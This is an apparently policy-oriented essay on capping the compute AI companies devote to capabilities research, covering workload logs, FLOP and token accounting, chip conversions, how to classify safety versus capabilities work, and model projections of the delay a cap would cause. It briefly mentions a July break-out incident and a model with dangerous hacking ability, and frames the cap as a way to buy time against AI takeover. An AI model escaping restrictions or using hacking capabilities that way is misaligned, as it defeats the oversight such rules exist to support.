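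The most useful evidence for designing a cap came from OpenAI's response to safety problems. OpenAI had already restricted some of its training after the July break-out, and on August 7 it imposed further restrictions on Astra, a new model that showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease.

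These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the chips beforehand and that total use fell by only about 2%. A regulator who looked only at Astra would have seen research compute fall by more than half. OpenAI thinks researchers mostly moved their work to models that the restrictions didn't cover. This is a real example, though from only one week at one company, of what critics of narrow limits expect.

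### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can estimate some companies' total compute use and spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI published an estimate that OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

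Estimates of how companies divide their compute are older and rougher. Press reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute spread over several years. OpenAI now has far more customers and uses agents far more, so this split is mainly of historical interest.

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, probably still takes only a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that the share at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was about 12% in 2025, excluding the runs for its Hailuo models, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. It finds a similar ratio at OpenAI. Adding up the final training runs of every released model would therefore miss most of the compute that a cap on R&D is meant to limit.

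Cloud providers' records could give better compute totals for companies that rent their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing the capacity that providers supply to each customer, but rates the method as only moderately effective and fairly intrusive. A provider may know how many chips a company rents but not whether the company uses them to train models or to serve customers.

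In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues list 14 metrics they want companies and outsiders to track, including the distribution of compute. They expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference, so a rising share for internal inference would be a sign of automation. They rate the metric as "relatively straightforward" for companies, but say that someone still has to develop systems to classify compute use. I think the rating applies to measuring total compute use, because most of the difficulty is in the classification.

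Chan and colleagues think no single metric is enough. If internal inference rises while the number of researchers falls, for instance, that is stronger evidence of automation than either change alone. They also suggest that governments collect compute figures confidentially and publish only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but rivals couldn't use the totals to check whether one company was complying with a cap.

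### One log entry for every job

The VCAD proposal contains a design for the missing records. In the log that Larsen and Dean propose, every workload has its own entry with the chip type and the chip-hours used. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | A named owner | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs or agents that the job started |
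| Internal inference | An API key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; R&D jobs that the agent launched |
| External inference | A customer's API key or login | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Monitoring | A named owner | Model; tokens; transcript; the work it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies who is sending requests to a model. The log would leave out transcripts that the company has promised not to retain. One sample entry is for a training job that uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and it lists the job's owner, program and dataset.

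The links between agents and jobs matter most for measuring compute per researcher. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a better way to filter training data, and the log then contains these entries:

| Entry | Job | Chip-hours | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Main research agent | 20 | The researcher |
| B | Three helper agents | 60 | A |
| C | Twelve training experiments | 6,000 | B |
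| D | Agent that analyses the results | 20 | A |

Without the links, the researcher appears to have used 20 chip-hours. To find the true figure, an auditor traces each job back through whatever started it until the chain reaches a person, then adds up every entry in the chain. The total is 6,100 chip-hours, about 300 times as much. Each chip-hour must be counted only once, so entry A must not include the hours of the jobs below it.

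The same links would show how much experiment compute agents control. In this example, internal inference is under 2% of the total, but agents launched everything else, so a cap on internal inference alone would cover very little of the compute in a project that AI was running almost entirely by itself. For this purpose, it would be more informative for Anthropic or OpenAI to publish the share of experiment chip-hours that agents start than the share of code that agents write.

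Some cases don't fit the chain. If an agent writes an experiment and a person launches it with one click, the log attributes the job to the person who launched it, not the agent that designed it. Several people may also share an API key, or a permanent agent may serve a whole team. Companies would need a rule for these cases, such as giving each agent one accountable owner or dividing its use equally among the team. The choice of rule changes the figure for each researcher but not the company's total, which is one reason to prefer a company-wide cap.

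In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% goes to customer traffic that the company later trains on, which they add to the capabilities total. Safeguard classifiers (models that detect misuse) and R&D with little effect on capabilities take 4% each, and the remaining 7% is idle. Larsen and Dean suggest a new disclosure every two weeks, which would make it much harder for a company to choose a convenient period to report.

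### Two ways to count operations

A log gives chip-hours and tokens. Some limits, such as training thresholds, use operations instead, and there are two common ways to estimate them. The chip formula starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. For example, 1,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for a day (86,400 seconds), perform about 3.5×10^22 operations.

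The token formula starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Many large models use only some of them for each token, and these are the active parameters. The factor of 2 comes from the two operations the model performs with each active weight, multiplying it by a number and adding the result to a running sum.

The largest omission from the token formula is often attention, in which the model relates a token to the text before it. The longer that text is, the more operations attention takes. In a standard design, it adds about 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where the layers are the successive stages of the calculation and the width is the number of values the model keeps for each token at each stage. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the token formula gives 2×10^11 operations per token. Such a model might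 have 96 layers and a width of 9,216. If it is writing at the end of a 100,000-token context, attention adds about 3.5×10^11 operations per token, so the true count is nearly three times what the formula gives. Some newer designs reduce the operations attention needs, but agents often work with very long contexts, so the omission is serious when measuring AI research.

The formula also leaves out draft tokens that a system generates and then discards, and the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. It applies only to running a model. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token, because the algorithm also calculates how to adjust each weight.

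### A worked example: 2,000 researchers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose each researcher's agents process 100 million tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The token formula gives:

2 × 10^11 parameters × 10^8 tokens = 2×10^19 FLOP per researcher per day

By this count, agent work for a company with 2,000 researchers would take 4×10^22 operations a day, or about 1.5×10^25 a year. The yearly total is about a seventh of the compute of a single training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

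The number of chips needed for a given amount of computation depends heavily on utilisation. At full speed, about 460 H100s could perform 4×10^22 operations in a day. If the chips reach only 10% of peak speed, which is plausible when a model writes one token at a time, the company needs about 4,600 to do the same work. A cap in chip-hours would count all 4,600, and nobody would have to trust the company's estimate of utilisation.

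daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes an extreme case in which use far exceeded 100 million tokens a day. Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days with a three-person team. The agents processed 603 billion tokens, or about 200 million per agent and 6.7 billion per person each day. If all 2,000 researchers in the example used as many tokens per person, the token formula would give about 10^27 operations a year, ten times a 10^26 training run.

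The same bill works out to about $2.16 per million tokens, which allows a rough conversion of OpenAI's figures. At that price, $600 a day buys nearly 280 million tokens and $7,000 buys more than 3 billion. These are guesses, since OpenAI's mix of models and tokens was surely different, but they suggest that 100 million tokens is, if anything, low for the median OpenAI researcher.

Dollars are a bad unit for a cap, though. Steinberger's bill would have been about $300,000 without a faster, more expensive service option. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the monthly cost per agent at roughly $13,000 with that option and $3,000 without it. If a company valued internal use at its own prices, it could loosen a dollar quota by cutting those prices.

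### Why tokens are an unreliable unit

Counting tokens avoids the pricing problem, but the same number of logged tokens can represent very different amounts of compute. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption of the worked example at a time.

| Case | Tokens in the log | FLOP by the token formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 million | 2×10^19 |
| 90% of the tokens come from a cache | 100 million | About 2×10^18 |
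| The model has 10 billion active parameters | 100 million | 2×10^18 |
| The log omits nine hidden tokens for each one it counts | 100 million | 2×10^20 |

A cache stores the intermediate results from text a model has already read, so the model doesn't have to process that text again. This saves agents a lot of compute because they reread the same instructions and files at every step. Steinberger's agents made 7.6 million requests, averaging about 79,000 tokens each, and much of that was probably repeated context. The 10^27 figure above could therefore be several times too high. A log should at least list cached tokens separately and record the context length, because new tokens still have to attend to the cached text.

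Hidden reasoning causes an error in the opposite direction. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see only the answer or a summary. Each hidden token takes as much compute to produce as a visible one. A company that counted only the visible text could greatly understate its use without secret chips or false entries, so the count has to come from the servers that run the model.

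The model's size is easier to correct for, because the log records which model handled each request. An auditor who knows that model's number of active parameters can adjust for it in the token formula. But companies usually keep that number confidential, so an auditor might have to see it without being allowed to publish it.

Progress in AI is the one change that officials can't correct for using logs. If a new model needs half as many tokens to complete the same experiment, a quota of 100 million tokens allows twice as much research, even though the number of tokens and perhaps the FLOP are unchanged. Officials could lower the quota with each new model, but they would need a reliable measure of research done per token, and the available measures are rough. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to intervene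 in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Token counts can also give the wrong impression of who makes decisions, because planning takes few words. OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction, which fits its statement that people set the research priorities. But an agent could choose the company's next large training run in a 50-token reply while another agent wrote millions of tokens of routine code.

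Chip-hours seem a better basis than tokens for a company-wide cap. They include the compute used for hidden reasoning, attention and discarded drafts, and an auditor can measure them without knowing the model's size. They are less convenient for measuring individual researchers' use, because a server handles requests from many people at once. If eight chips process 20 million tokens in an hour and 1% of those tokens came from one researcher, a simple rule would assign that researcher 0.08 chip-hours. Tokens are therefore still useful for dividing a measured total of chip-hours among researchers.

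### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

A company usually converts its chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the speed of each type by that of an H100. But chips have several speeds, and the ratio depends on which speed the company uses.

Nvidia's H200 performs arithmetic at the same peak rate as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. Training speed depends mainly on arithmetic, while the speed of generating tokens often depends on memory. An H200 can therefore reasonably be counted as either 1.0 or about 1.4 H100s.

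Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s for research and 50,000 H200s to serve customers. If it converts the H200s to H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed, research takes 50% of its compute. If it converts by memory speed, the H200s count as about 72,000 H100s, and the research share falls to 41%. The company would therefore exceed a 45% cap only under the first conversion, even though its work is the same in both cases.

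The gap can be larger for newer chips, which can do arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers. An Nvidia B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. It is about 4.5 times as fast when each chip runs at its fastest precision, which is 4-bit for the B200 and 8-bit for the H100. Google's and Amazon's own chips are harder still to compare, since their designs differ more from Nvidia's.

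The conversion error cancels out of a percentage if the company uses the same mix of chips for everything. It matters when research and customers get different hardware, and companies could deliberately put research on whichever chips the conversion undervalues. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their ratios with each disclosure, which makes the choice visible but still lets companies choose ratios that suit them. A percentage cap in law, such as SB 27's, would work better with a single table of ratios for all companies, fixed by officials before anyone reports. Those ratios would be somewhat wrong for many jobs, so an auditor could calculate the share twice, by arithmetic speed and by memory speed, and look more closely at any company that meets the cap on only one measure.

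## Expert classification: which work counts as capabilities research

A shared conversion table would settle how much each job adds to a company's total, but someone must also decide which jobs count as capabilities R&D. That decision matters more once a cap takes effect. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, capabilities work takes 66% of compute and other R&D takes 4%. If all of that other R&D were mislabelled capabilities work, the true capabilities share would be 70%, or 6% more than reported. After the company moves compute out of capabilities work, the figures are 20% and 11%, so with the same mistake the true share would be 31%, or 55% more than reported.

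A cap also gives people a reason to mislabel capabilities research. Larsen and Dean list this among the forms of cheating that worry them most, and they point out that it can happen without deliberate lies. A manager who needs chips for a borderline project will naturally describe it in terms of safety, and exaggerations too small to notice in one project can add up across hundreds.

### The Westover–Sheffield definition

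In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start with what a definition has to achieve. A tight limit on capabilities work should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rearrange or redescribe their work to avoid the limit. Experts should also mostly agree on which work counts as capabilities, though they needn't agree on how useful it is. For example, two experts might disagree about whether a new way to clean training data will help much but agree that it counts as capabilities work.

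Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject this option because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exclude some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as narrow. A study of how often a finished model lies to its users seems narrow, but a new method for making models follow instructions does not, because it could improve almost everything they do. If these exclusions prove too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both and count that work towards the cap.

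They think the boundary is too fuzzy for the label to show whether a particular project will improve capabilities. In doubtful cases, they would much rather count harmless work as capabilities research (a false positive) than let work that speeds up AI escape the cap (a false negative). They also think it doesn't matter how the definition classifies projects that use very little compute.

The preference for false positives protects the cap, but it may reduce safety research. Suppose a company is allowed to use 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D and has safety projects that use 4%. If those projects count as capabilities work, they take up more than a quarter of the allowance, leaving less for the company's next model. A company in a close race would probably cut the safety projects first.

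Exempting small uses from a compute limit makes sense as long as the exemption applies to a whole activity and not to each job. If officials exempted every job under 100 chip-hours, a company could run 1,000 experiments of 90 chip-hours each and use 90,000 chip-hours outside the limit.

Larsen and Dean's working definition of capabilities research counts work with "any positive capabilities effects", but they define non-capabilities R&D as R&D with "minimal" effects on capabilities. Much safety research probably has minimal but positive effects, so it could fit both definitions, and an auditor would need to know which takes priority.

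### Five borderline cases

Suppose a coding agent repairs the software that restarts a training run after a chip fails. Larsen and Dean would count the agent's compute as capabilities R&D, because they include internal inference that supports training. Westover and Sheffield probably would too, since they prefer false positives. If the agent used only 20 chip-hours, the classification hardly matters under a compute cap. The repair might save thousands of chip-hours, but the training run counts towards the cap anyway. Under a deployment lag, the classification would matter a great deal, because even a small repair by a model still in its waiting period could break the rule.

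Experts would disagree more about infrastructure that research and customers share. If the agent makes a model generate text 20% faster, the company can serve its customers more cheaply, and its research agents also get more done on every chip. An engineer on the customer side could sincerely call this product work, but capabilities seems the safer label because the speedup also benefits research.

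A safety experiment that also improves training is harder to classify. Researchers might remove examples of deceit from a dataset to see whether the model lies less, and find that it also learns faster from the cleaned data. This is capabilities work by Larsen and Dean's definition, but nobody knew about the benefit when the job started. If the company labels jobs in advance, the label depends on the researchers' stated aim. If an auditor relabels jobs afterwards, a safety team can't predict how much of the company's allowance it will use, and it has a reason not to look for side effects.

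The effects can also take years to appear. Safety researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The method later helped turn language models into popular commercial products.

People in AI safety have long disagreed about how common such cases are. In the comments on *request stop advancing ai capabilities* (So8res, 2023), a LessWrong post, one person argued that nobody can cleanly separate capabilities research from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because a tool that reveals what a model is computing also helps engineers debug it. Another replied that researchers can separate them by testing a model's general ability and its safety before and after a change to see which improves. This commenter thought interpretability had brought almost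 no capability gains so far. Someone else offered Hyena Hierarchy as a possible counterexample. This model design might handle much longer texts, and its paper cites interpretability research.

Measurement would work reasonably well for the cleaned dataset, because researchers can train one model with it and one without. It would work badly for a general insight that someone else may use in a different design two years later.

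Evaluations raise a different problem, because the label depends on what the company does with the results. A test of whether a finished model can help someone build a biological weapon looks like safety work. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, SB 27 would let developers evaluate a new model during its waiting period. But researchers also constantly run evaluations to find out which experiments worked, which is an ordinary part of capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean count evaluations as internal inference, which they then divide between capabilities and safety.

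One sample entry in their workload log records 12,400 chip-hours for a program called "evals.py" and a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". The program's name suggests a test, but the dataset's name suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so an auditor would have to read the code and ask where the results went to learn what the job was for. Even then, experts could disagree about how to classify a test of AI research skill, because the company could use the scores both to spot danger and to see which model would make the best research agent.

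A button that sends a spreadsheet to an existing model is easy to classify as product development, and building it takes almost no compute. Training the model further to make it better at spreadsheets takes more compute and is harder to classify, because it might also improve the model's general reasoning.

Coding products would probably cause the most argument, because a company that trains a better coding agent for customers also improves the agent its own researchers use. One expert might call the training narrow because it covers a single skill with a large paying market, while another might answer that AI R&D automation depends on that skill more than on any other. Since the cap exists to slow this automation, it seems right to count the training as capabilities research, even though companies would lose some ordinary product work.

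Customer conversations first count as external inference, which the cap doesn't limit. If the company later trains on them, or on a paraphrase, Larsen and Dean move the compute used to generate them into the capabilities total. This is awkward because a company might serve a customer in January and not train on the conversation until June, after about ten fortnightly disclosures had gone out.

Experts could also disagree about how much compute to count. Suppose the company searches a million conversations and trains on the best 10,000. Experts could reasonably count only the compute used for those 10,000, about 1% of the total, or count all of it because the company needed the whole million to find them. They might disagree again if engineers never trained on the conversations, but read a summary of customers' complaints and designed new training tasks to address them.

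The AI Futures Project proposes a ban on training with customer data or any other data a company retains from external inference. The ban would avoid this accounting and is much easier to define. Read literally, though, it would also stop a company from training its misuse classifiers on real attacks.

Neither rule fully covers AI research done outside the company. Lifland warns that someone could use models serving outside customers to do AI research and then sneak the results back into the company, or that a company could use a rival's models for its own research. Lifland and colleagues say SB 27 has a similar gap, because a startup could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without any of that compute counting towards the developer's cap.

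### Whether experts would agree

Larsen and Dean would have AI models and people work together to classify the workloads. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how often human experts or AI classifiers agree when they apply such a definition to real workloads. Westover and Sheffield's requirement that experts largely agree is therefore still an aim, and the cases above suggest it may be hard to meet.

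A basic test would be simple. Several experts and AI models would independently label the same few hundred jobs from a company's log. The percentage of matching labels would be misleading by itself, because most research jobs at an AI company probably belong under capabilities. Suppose two experts each give that label to 85% of the jobs and agree on 90% of all jobs. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

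κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts in this example are about 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

For a cap, the number of disputed chip-hours matters more than the number of disputed jobs. The disputed jobs might use 1% of the company's compute if the experts disagree only about small evaluations, but 30% if they also disagree about one large training run. The testers should report agreement by compute as well as by job.

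They should also test whether wording changes the result. Each classifier could label the same job twice, once from a neutral description and once from one that the company has rewritten to emphasise safety. If the label changes, companies could escape the cap by reframing their work, which Westover and Sheffield specifically want to prevent.

### Avoiding the judgement

Officials could avoid most of these disputes by counting all internal work as capabilities R&D. An auditor would then only have to separate internal work from work done for customers. But safety research would compete with capabilities research for the same allowance. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company that reports 20% would have to report at least 31%. If the cap stayed at 20%, the company would have to cut at least 11 percentage points of work, and it could choose to cut safety research. If officials raised the cap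 to 31% to allow for safety research, the company could use the whole allowance for capabilities. Officials could also set a minimum for safety research, but someone would then have to decide what counts as safety research, which is the kind of judgement they were trying to avoid.

Another option is to require publication. The AI Futures Project designed its publication rule for a minimum share of compute for safety research, but officials could adapt it to a cap by exempting safety compute only if the company publishes the code and results. A company that used exempt compute for capabilities research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, and outsiders could spot blatant abuse.

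Requiring a company to publish everything could make its safety research less relevant. The company might not let safety teams experiment with its production code or newest algorithms, because publication would reveal them. The teams would then study older or simpler systems and could miss problems that appear only in the latest ones.

The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise. Companies would publish the results of all exempt work by default, but could withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would have the complete records and make sure the company published any capabilities progress. This reintroduces some of the difficult judgement, since an auditor has to recognise a capabilities advance to know whether a redaction hides one.

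Publication also doesn't stop capabilities research from speeding up AI. A better training method in a published safety paper could help every company, including foreign ones that the cap doesn't cover. The company with the most chips might still gain the most from it. The AI Futures Project is wary of such leaks. It supports publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but only safety research under its domestic proposal.

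The group considers assessment by auditors a competitive alternative. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capabilities insights from it to its frontier models. In the original proposal, officials would use these estimates to adjust the minimum safety share. Under a cap, they could count part of the safety compute against the company's capabilities allowance. At the rate the AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling, five chip-hours of safety work would count as one chip-hour of capabilities work.

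Safety teams could then use the newest systems without publishing anything that helps a rival. But the auditors would need to understand the company's best methods and judge whether the company would have found the same insights anyway. The company would know far more about both than the auditors. An error could also be large compared with a tight cap. If every five chip-hours of safety research were really worth two of capabilities R&D, a company that spent 25% of its compute on safety would get the equivalent of 10% of its compute in capabilities R&D, twice the 5% the auditors had counted.

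Gan's model roughly estimates how much these side effects could speed up research. In its main scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute for capabilities work. If a company used 5% of its compute for capabilities R&D and the side effects were equivalent to another 5%, it would progress about 41% faster than without them. If the side effects were equivalent to 10%, it would progress about 73% faster. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing compute shares before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. The side effects are therefore worth measuring even if the cap doesn't depend on the estimate.

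For a first cap, a limited exemption for published work seems most practical. Officials could count all other internal R&D as capabilities work. Safety teams could still study the newest models privately, but that work would count toward the cap. The exemption could start at 5% of compute, like the AI Futures Project's safety share. If a company under a 15% cap used the whole exemption for capabilities work, its true capabilities share would be 20%, and by Gan's square-root rule its research would be about 15% faster than the cap intended.

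## Model projections: how much a cap would slow AI progress

The best-known estimate is from Larsen and Dean, who estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. Their figure is a projection from a model, as any such figure has to be for now, because no company has yet run its research under a cap. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable arrangement in place.

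### What the AI Futures Project modelled

The AI Futures Project's model tracks AI progress through milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. A later one is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's worked example, progress from the first of these to the second takes 18 months at full speed and longer under a cap.

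Larsen and Dean name four inputs that a policy could reduce: training compute, experiment compute, human labour and automated labour. A cap on all R&D compute reduces all of them except human labour, because automated labour also runs on chips.

The AI Futures Project's August modelling tested a much tighter limit than 15%. It applied the group's minimum shares once companies reached the Automated Coder. Those minimums left 5% of compute for capabilities R&D, and the side effects of safety research were worth another 5%, so the runs in effect simulate a company with 10% of its compute there. The group ran the model twice, with the median parameters of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

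How much a cap slows progress depends heavily on when it starts. Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues, whose own medians fall later in 2027. The limits in SB 27 would begin on April 1. If Kokotajlo is right, most of the progress toward that milestone would have happened by then, and the cap could delay only what came afterwards. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, "quite optimistically", delay progress by a year or so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also describes a short timeline, saying a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment of Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

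### A toy calculation

This illustrative calculation doesn't come from the AI Futures Project's model. Suppose a company cuts capabilities R&D from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in Larsen and Dean's example. It keeps 20/66, or about 30%, of its research compute. If research speed is proportional to the square root of that compute, progress runs at √0.30, or about 55%, of its former rate, and a month's work takes about 1.8 months.

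A common guess is that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Gan uses this rule. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) in effect uses it too, estimating that 3.5 times as much compute makes research roughly 1.9 times as fast (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87). Neither figure is a measurement of how a frontier company's research responds to a large cut in compute.

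The company's total compute also keeps growing. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the 20% share provides as much compute after 1.3 years as the 66% share did at the start. If it grows fourfold a year, the 20% share reaches that level in about ten months.

The cap still has an effect after that, since without it the company would have 3.3 times as much research compute. But the total delay can't exceed 1.3 years, because from then on the capped company always has the research compute it would have had 1.3 years earlier without the cap. The delay is actually shorter, because the company also made some progress during those 1.3 years.

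To avoid this ceiling, officials would have to lower the percentage as companies grow. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold each year, holding its research compute constant would mean cutting the cap from 20% to 8% after one year and to about 3% after two.

### Adding the feedback loop

The toy calculation leaves out the effect of better models on research. Gan's model includes it and takes its 18-month schedule from the AI Futures Project's example, so it gives some idea of which assumptions a longer or shorter delay depends on. Its central equation is:

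rate of progress = φ(capability) × √(research share × total compute)

Here φ is how productive research is with a model of a given capability. Gan sets φ so that, with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start, and assumes that total compute doubles every six months.

Surprisingly, φ has no effect on the total delay once the full-speed schedule is fixed. Reaching the end takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, meaning the square-root term added up over time, and a cap changes only how quickly the company accumulates it. The time needed is:

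months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/*m*)

where *m* is the company's pace under the cap as a fraction of its uncapped pace at the same capability and date. The 1.83 is 2^1.5 − 1, from capacity that doubles every twelve months over a period of 18 months. A cut from 66% to 15% gives *m* = √(15/66) ≈ 0.48, so the company needs about 27 months, a delay of nine.

The table applies the same method to other assumptions, changing one at a time. Progress at full speed still takes 18 months when compute growth or the exponent changes.

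| Assumption | Delay from a 15% cap |
|---|---|
| Original case | 9 months |
| The company starts with 50% of its compute in R&D | 7 months |
| Full speed takes only 6 months | 5 months |
| Speed varies with the fourth root of compute (exponent 0.25) | 6 months |
| Speed varies with compute to the power 0.75 | 11 months |
| Total compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 11 months |
| Total compute doesn't grow | 20 months |

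Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay is therefore plausible, though somewhat high if compute keeps doubling every six months. The delay depends most on how fast compute grows, which is also one of the easier assumptions to check from outside. The share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D at the start is less certain. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were capabilities R&D, the delay would be ten months, but some of it surely went to other uses.

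Under the August assumptions, in which the share drops from Gan's starting 50% to an effective 10%, the delay is also about ten months. Without side effects from safety research, it would be 15 months. If the side effects were three times as large as the AI Futures Project assumed, it would be five to six months. An error in classifying safety work could therefore matter as much as an error in the model.

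Most of the delay also comes early. In the original case, the company loses almost five months on the progress it would have made in the first six months at full speed, and less than two months on the progress it would have made in the last six. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's criticism of constant percentages.

Comparing a cap with uninterrupted full speed may overstate how much the cap would slow progress. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. A slower transition isn't automatically safer, though. Gan separates the danger of training each stronger model, which a delay doesn't change, from the danger of running a model month after month, which a delay increases. In Gan's risk model, the extra months reduce risk only because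 safety researchers use them to learn.

### Experiments, researchers or coordination

The exponent in these calculations depends on what limits AI research, which is disputed. Some people think the limit is the number of capable researchers, and others think it is the compute for experiments. A newer argument concerns how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for researchers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI can do all of AI research, better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. New ideas also get harder to find. The outcome depends on a ratio that Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes as:

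*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. That more than doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

Eth and Davidson estimated efficiency gains from data. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved about every four. They took six months as a compromise and judged that research effort had probably grown more slowly than efficiency. The efficiency trends are measurements with wide error bars (5 to 14 months for the eight-month figure), but the explosion is a projection that assumes the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort will stay the same after automation.

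They acknowledge that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that training a new model can take months. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, since more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and shorten training runs.

If these projections are right, AI labour is an important target for a cap but hard to limit in chip-hours. With efficiency doubling every six months, an allowance that runs 10,000 agents today would run 40,000 equally good ones in a year. A cap on all R&D compute would have the same weakness, but it would at least slow the experiments that produce the efficiency gains.

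The argument for the importance of experiments is that ideas are of little use until someone tests them. Tadepalli adds that chips are also of little use unless someone proposes good tests to run on them. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, which makes the two kinds of cap easy to compare.

Suppose AI agents do all the research at a company, and their labour is proportional to the number of chips that run them. Under this formula, the company progresses fastest with 55% of its research chips on agents and 45% on experiments. If officials cut all R&D compute by 70%, progress also falls by 70%, because the exponents add up to 1. If they instead cut only the agents' chips by 70% and the company moves those chips to experiments, progress falls by 32%.

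If people still do most of the work, a 70% cut in experiment compute leaves progress at about 58% of its old rate, compared with 30% at the automated company. By this formula, a cap on all R&D compute slows progress more as AI replaces human researchers, which is when the cap's supporters most want it to work. Gan's model doesn't include this effect because it uses a constant square root.

Running twice as many researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because they may have the same idea or have to wait for each other's results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) notes that growth models usually leave this out. In those models, enough researchers could advance technology arbitrarily fast, yet no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

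Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" (such as software for coordinating teams of agents) that divides up the work and combines the results. In AI research, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a million agents are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another. Agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share logs directly, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit on parallel work once, without removing it.

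What follows depends on how quickly the coordination tools improve:

- **They keep pace with research inputs.** The usual forecasts of an explosion survive.
- **They improve faster than the rest of the technology but more slowly than research inputs.** The explosion still happens, only later.
- **They improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the rate of progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

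If coordination is in short supply, both kinds of cap would slow progress less than the models predict. A company that runs a million agents but can usefully employ only 200,000 at once could switch off 80% of them and lose almost nothing. A cap also wouldn't much lengthen a sequence of steps that have to happen in order, because extra chips don't shorten it. Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the more important bottleneck in the past, which suggests that a cap would work now but might lose some of its effect after automation, unless officials tightened it.

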